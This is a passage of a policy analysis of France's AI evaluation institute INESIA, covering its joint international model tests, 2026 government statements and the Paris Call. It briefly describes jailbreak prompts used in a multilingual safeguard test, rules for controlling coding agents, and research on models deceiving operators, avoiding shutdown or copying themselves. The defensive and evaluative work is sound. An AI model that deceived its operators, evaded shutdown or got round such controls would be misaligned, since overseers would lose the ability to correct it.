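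Some of this is less convincing. The draft still has blanks where the numbers of supporting experts and organisations should be. It claims in one place that the Commission ignored "a significant portion" of AI experts and in another that it ignored the majority, which is a much stronger claim. Some of its examples are more solid, such as the easily checked claim that the Commission confused a short statement on extinction risk, signed by hundreds of experts, with a different group's open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

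Its best point is that the Commission judged risks by what AI could already do. This matters most for open models, because a company cannot take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download. The government therefore needs to know not only that today's models give little help to someone making a biological weapon, but also when that will change. It can only find out by testing each new generation.

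*Introduction to French AI Policy* gives a simpler explanation for the French position than conflicts of interest. France had only about 20 people working on AI safety, and hardly anyone had presented their arguments to the government. This explanation is plausible but slightly overstated, because Institut Montaigne had already argued for testing frontier models, and in May 2024 the government announced the evaluation centre that preceded INESIA.

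### Why launch INESIA ten days before the summit?

Officials may have wanted to protect safety work from the politics of the summit by giving it a home inside the state. The planned evaluation centre supports this reading, because it shows that the idea was at least eight months old and was not invented for the summit. The choice of the SGDSN as one of the two leaders also supports it, since a security secretariat will still care about dangerous models when summit priorities change. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of ANSSI, led the summit's theme on security and safety, so the state's cybersecurity specialists were already close to the subject.

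The other reading is that France needed an institute to show its guests and created the cheapest one it could. Chappaz's hearings support this more than the first reading. On 18 March the deputy Christelle D'Intorni asked her what resources INESIA would have and whether it might be just a "petit observatoire" (small observatory). Chappaz answered that the government had taken a pragmatic approach, pooling existing institutes instead of adding another structure "avec le coût budgétaire associé" (with the associated budgetary cost). She gave no figures for INESIA's money or staff, though earlier in the same reply she had given a project-by-project breakdown of the €109 billion.

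Later in the hearing she named INESIA beside Viginum as a source of expertise on malicious uses of AI. When she spoke to the defence committee on 26 March about cyber threats and AI, nobody mentioned INESIA, although she named both of its steering bodies in her opening remarks. That hearing was about defence strategy, so this is weak evidence, but a minister who saw the institute as central to AI security would probably have mentioned it. The delay in funding INESIA also suggests that it was not seen as central.

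The Seoul texts did not force France to act, so the second reading goes too far if it means that they did. The leaders there only supported efforts to create or expand "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". France could have pointed to Inria's research and LNE's testing without creating anything new, but it chose to set up a named institute, join the international network with it and plan €36 million for its work. The summit probably explains when the institute was created and why its arrangements were thin, but France's wish for some capacity to test AI was older and seems to have been genuine.

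## What has INESIA done, and does it deal with frontier risks?

INESIA deals with frontier risks, but they are a small part of its public record, which consists mostly of tests run jointly with other countries. Cyberattacks were the only severe risk those tests clearly covered. INESIA published its first work of its own on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its launch. The French state's statements on severe risks changed much more during 2026 than INESIA's visible work did.

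### The work programme

INESIA's programme for 2026 and 2027 has, broadly, three parts: support for regulation, systemic risks, and performance and reliability. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for companies that build such models names four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
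- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A programme that covers systemic risks therefore includes frontier risks on paper. It also includes loss of control, which supports the broad reading of "sécurité" in INESIA's name.

### The joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024, with France among its ten founding members. The network had run three joint tests by the summer of 2025.

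| Test | Models | Tasks | France's part | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, use of several languages | None; the United States, Britain and Singapore ran it before INESIA existed | Small differences in method can change a model's score |
| First half of 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Refusing harmful requests in ten languages | One of nine participants; French was one of the languages | Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm |
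| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks | One of nine participants | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

In the language test, which Singapore led, the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. These included requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, attempts to obtain private data or copyrighted material, and "jailbreaks", which are worded to get round a model's safeguards. A second AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human speakers of the language checked its judgements. The AI judge was less reliable in some languages than in others. Testing in several languages matters for France because an American company's safety test in English may reveal little about how its model behaves in French.

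The July 2025 test was closer to frontier risks. It tested agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with software tools. Singapore led the part on leaks and fraud, and Britain the part on cyberattacks. The participants took their tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in the testing method than in ranking the models. An agent often does better if testers allow it more attempts or more computing time, so two institutes can get different scores for the same model. Governments need to agree on these settings before they can compare results or set a common threshold for danger.

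These exercises were useful, but they are weak evidence of what INESIA can do alone. Singapore and Britain led the tests France took part in, and the whole group produced the results. The language test also used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so INESIA didn't have to persuade a company to give it access.

### Why the network dropped "safety" from its name

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its two largest institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network's old name no longer fit the members well, and it had become awkward for an American administration that associated "AI safety" with heavy regulation.

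The new name describes what the network had already been doing, which was mostly working out how to measure things. Its February 2026 statement on evaluations continued that work and dealt with methods, not with whether any particular model was dangerous. The new name probably made little difference to the tests themselves, but it made it easier for a member to stay in the network without saying that it worked on severe risks. INESIA did not need to change its own name, which already included "évaluation".

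### INESIA's first publication

INESIA first presented work of its own in the release of 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described the release as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety while far behind the United States and China in building models. The strategy is sensible because testing a leading model costs far less than training one. It also gives the government a diplomatic reason to support INESIA, which may protect the institute better than general worry about AI would.

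The publication answers the complaint that INESIA had produced nothing under its own name. It would do more to reduce doubts about the institute's capacity if the tests covered a company's unreleased model, because that would show the company trusted French evaluators enough to give them access. Testing models already on sale can still reveal problems, but any competent university laboratory could do it.

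INESIA's access to models may also depend on the US government. SecurityWeek reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. A similar order could shut INESIA out of an American model even if the company wanted its help, because French civil servants are foreign nationals. France has one important AI company, Mistral, but most of the models a French evaluator would worry about are American or Chinese.

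### Work that members publish in their own names

INESIA's members, especially ANSSI, do much of the French state's technical work on AI risks. Some of this work is close to INESIA's own subject, as three examples from 2026 show.

CERT-FR (2026), ANSSI's incident response team, published an overview of the threats linked to generative AI, covering both attackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems. It noted that defenders use the same models to improve security, and that the threat needs regular reassessment because uses are changing fast.

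Later in the year, several publications reported that AI had made progress on mathematical problems relevant to encryption. Within days, ANSSI issued a notice on what this meant for cryptography. A state needs this kind of quick technical judgement when a new capability appears, and France got it from ANSSI, a member of INESIA, rather than from INESIA itself.

The third example is about keeping AI agents under control. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), from the state's digital directorate, sets rules for civil servants who use AI agents to write software. ANSSI helped with the security requirements. Seventeen of the twenty rules are compulsory, including these:

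- A human approves every change to the shared code and remains responsible for it.
- Security never depends only on the instructions given to the agent.
- The agent works under restrictions that limit the harm it could do, including isolation from other systems.
- The agent cannot alter the activity logs, or change on its own the automated system that tests and releases software.

These rules would help whether an attacker hijacked the agent or the agent misbehaved by itself. They are a modest, practical defence against loss of control, although DINUM presents them as ordinary software security. They don't cover classified systems or cyberdefence operations, where a failure could be more serious.

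INESIA is designed to work through its members, so it is hard to say how much credit it deserves for their work. Ignoring that work would unfairly make the institute look nearly idle, but much of it would have happened without INESIA. ANSSI, for example, has long published threat reports and technical notices. It is reasonable to credit INESIA only with work that needed the institute. That includes the joint international tests, because the network works through one member per country, but almost certainly not ANSSI's notice on cryptography.

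Sorting the record by subject makes the gaps clearer. The middle column leaves out the December 2026 publication.

| Subject | Work by INESIA or with the network | Related work by members or other state bodies | Frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of the July 2025 agent test | Reference document on AI cyber risks, signed by all four members; CERT-FR's overview; ANSSI's notice | Yes, at the severe end |
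| Biological weapons | No known public test | Little published, perhaps partly because of secrecy | Yes |
| Loss of control | No known public test | DINUM's rules for coding agents | Yes |
| Manipulation | Fraud tasks in the agent test, which are only loosely related | PEReN and Viginum's work on detecting AI-made content | Sometimes |
| Reliability | Language test; tests of leaks by agents | LNE's evaluations; Inria's research programme | Mostly not |
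| Support for regulators | One part of the work programme | PEReN's and ANSSI's technical help | Mostly not |

The lack of published work on biological weapons and loss of control is the most worrying gap. Secrecy could partly explain the gap on biological weapons, since a government would be foolish to publish details of how a model helped someone make a pathogen. But it can still disclose that it ran a test and give a general result, as the British institute has done. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for loss of control, because researchers openly publish tests of whether models deceive their operators or try to avoid being shut down, and Inria has the skills to run them.

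### Did the state's position change in 2026?

President Macron's emphasis at the end of 2025 was much the same as at the Paris summit. At an event on 25 November to promote European AI, he made simpler rules one of three priorities for Europe, Science|Business reported. At the next global AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, he spoke about training more AI scientists, creating jobs and protecting children from AI and digital abuse, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Macron tells AI summit he’s determined to ‘shape rules’ with allies* (2026). He was willing to talk about rules, but the harms he raised were familiar ones.

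In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit flaws in software, including browsers and operating systems. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, which advises the government, responded the same month with a short note, *IA et cybersécurité* (2026). The council described reactions to Mythos as ranging from panic to denial and tried to find a position between them, starting from the point that cybersecurity has always been a contest between attack and defence. That is a fair reason not to panic, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first, but it is less reassuring for a hospital that takes months to install a fix.

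The note matters partly because the government's own advisers were discussing what a specific model, Mythos, could do. A year earlier, the AI minister had said the danger lay only in how AI is used. The advisers still treated Mythos as a cybersecurity problem, a kind of problem French officials already knew how to handle.

Macron went further in June at the G7 summit in Evian, where he urged the rich democracies to regulate advanced AI together, according to SecurityWeek. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their ban on foreign users as nationalistic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called at the same meeting for an international forum to draw up limits and said safety should not be left to technology companies.

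In September the UN Security Council held a session on AI, which Puel (2026) called unprecedented in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*. The French foreign minister later discussed the session. Macron held a defence council on AI in October.

### The meeting of 9 November

The clearest change came on 9 November 2026, when Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and online, to discuss the security of the most advanced models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the participants included representatives of eight countries, along with international organisations, companies and researchers. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the invitations were sent under a series called Global Tech Thinkers.

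The participants' declaration, published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes much of what the Paris summit's declaration had left out. It discusses frontier models directly and describes their risks as global. Its authors found agreement on three needs:

- a clear and predictable regulatory framework
- quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification
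- rigorous standards for evaluation

They then committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools that are updated as the models advance. They also cited the safety commitments the companies made in Seoul as a foundation for the work.

Macron summarised the result on X in slightly different terms, as Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported. He listed better independent public assessments of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. He also wrote that AI's rapid progress "poses real risks to our collective security". Institutes like INESIA exist to carry out independent public assessments, so the President has now given INESIA a much stronger mandate, in words, than it had at its launch.

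Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that after the November meeting, Britain, which had refused to sign the 2025 declaration, wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. This supports the view that France could have had British backing earlier for a text on severe risks.

The ambiguity of "sécurité" also appears in the Call. The English title has "safety and security", while the French title, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has only "sécurité". But the French text opens by asking for AI that is both "sûre" and "sécurisée", so "sécurité" in the title evidently covers both ideas. That makes it harder to argue that the word means only "security" in INESIA's name.

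There are good reasons not to overstate the Call's importance. It is a declaration, and the framework it commits to can take years to build. Its stated ambition is to lay foundations for "safe adoption", which is close to the economic argument the government made for INESIA in January 2025. Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026) reported that on 3 December, less than a month after the Call, Macron was again pressing Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China. France has added frontier risks to its agenda without giving up its innovation-first policy.

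Legislation has also lagged behind speeches. The day after the October defence council, Loupia pointed out that companies' new security duties depended on a cybersecurity bill that the Assemblée nationale had still not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

### A proposal to test chatbots like medicines

The day after the November meeting, a separate commission gave Macron a 177-page report on generative AI and human vulnerability. Its nine members, led by an AI researcher and two psychiatrists, had held 55 hearings since February. Their most far-reaching recommendation was that consumer systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini should have to pass an evaluation before going on sale in France, and further evaluations to stay on the market, as medicines do. Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026) reported that professional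 tools would be exempt. The commission also wanted to give authorities and approved researchers access to data on how companies train models and make money from them, and how people use them.

This would be a much stronger power than anything INESIA has, but its purpose is different. The report, which the Élysée published, covers loss of critical thinking, emotional attachment to chatbots, mental health and AI toys. These are real harms, and some already affect children. A panel looking for them might not check whether the same model could break into a power company's network. The exemption for professional tools would also exclude many of the coding agents that are best at cyberattacks.

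If the government accepted the proposal, INESIA's members would be obvious candidates to carry out the tests. That could bring the institute money and a legal right to examine models, but it could also occupy its small teams with testing consumer products and leave them even less time for frontier risks.

### What safety groups still ask for

CeSIA, the French AI safety organisation, wants governments to prepare for misuse before it happens. It and the Paris Peace Forum, which organises meetings on international problems, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. Their July 2026 white paper argued that research of this kind falls short of the need, for example on the software behind energy grids, hospitals and banks, where the skill needed for an attack is changing faster than anyone can track (Paris Peace Forum, 2026). Inria's new evaluation programme meets part of this need by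 studying how to evaluate models, but it is not a standing team that tests each important model as it appears.

CeSIA also helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people backed when it opened in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, such as copying itself without permission or launching nuclear weapons. A common framework for managing risk is a milder aim than a ban, but a ban would need the same technical work, because enforcing a rule against self-copying requires a reliable test of whether a model can copy itself.

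PauseAI France goes further and wants an international halt to developing the most powerful systems until researchers can show that they are safe. The government has given no sign of accepting this, and Macron has instead called for faster investment. CeSIA's demands are much closer to what he endorsed in November. The main disagreement there is whether the promised evaluations will be frequent, independent and backed by consequences for a company whose model fails.
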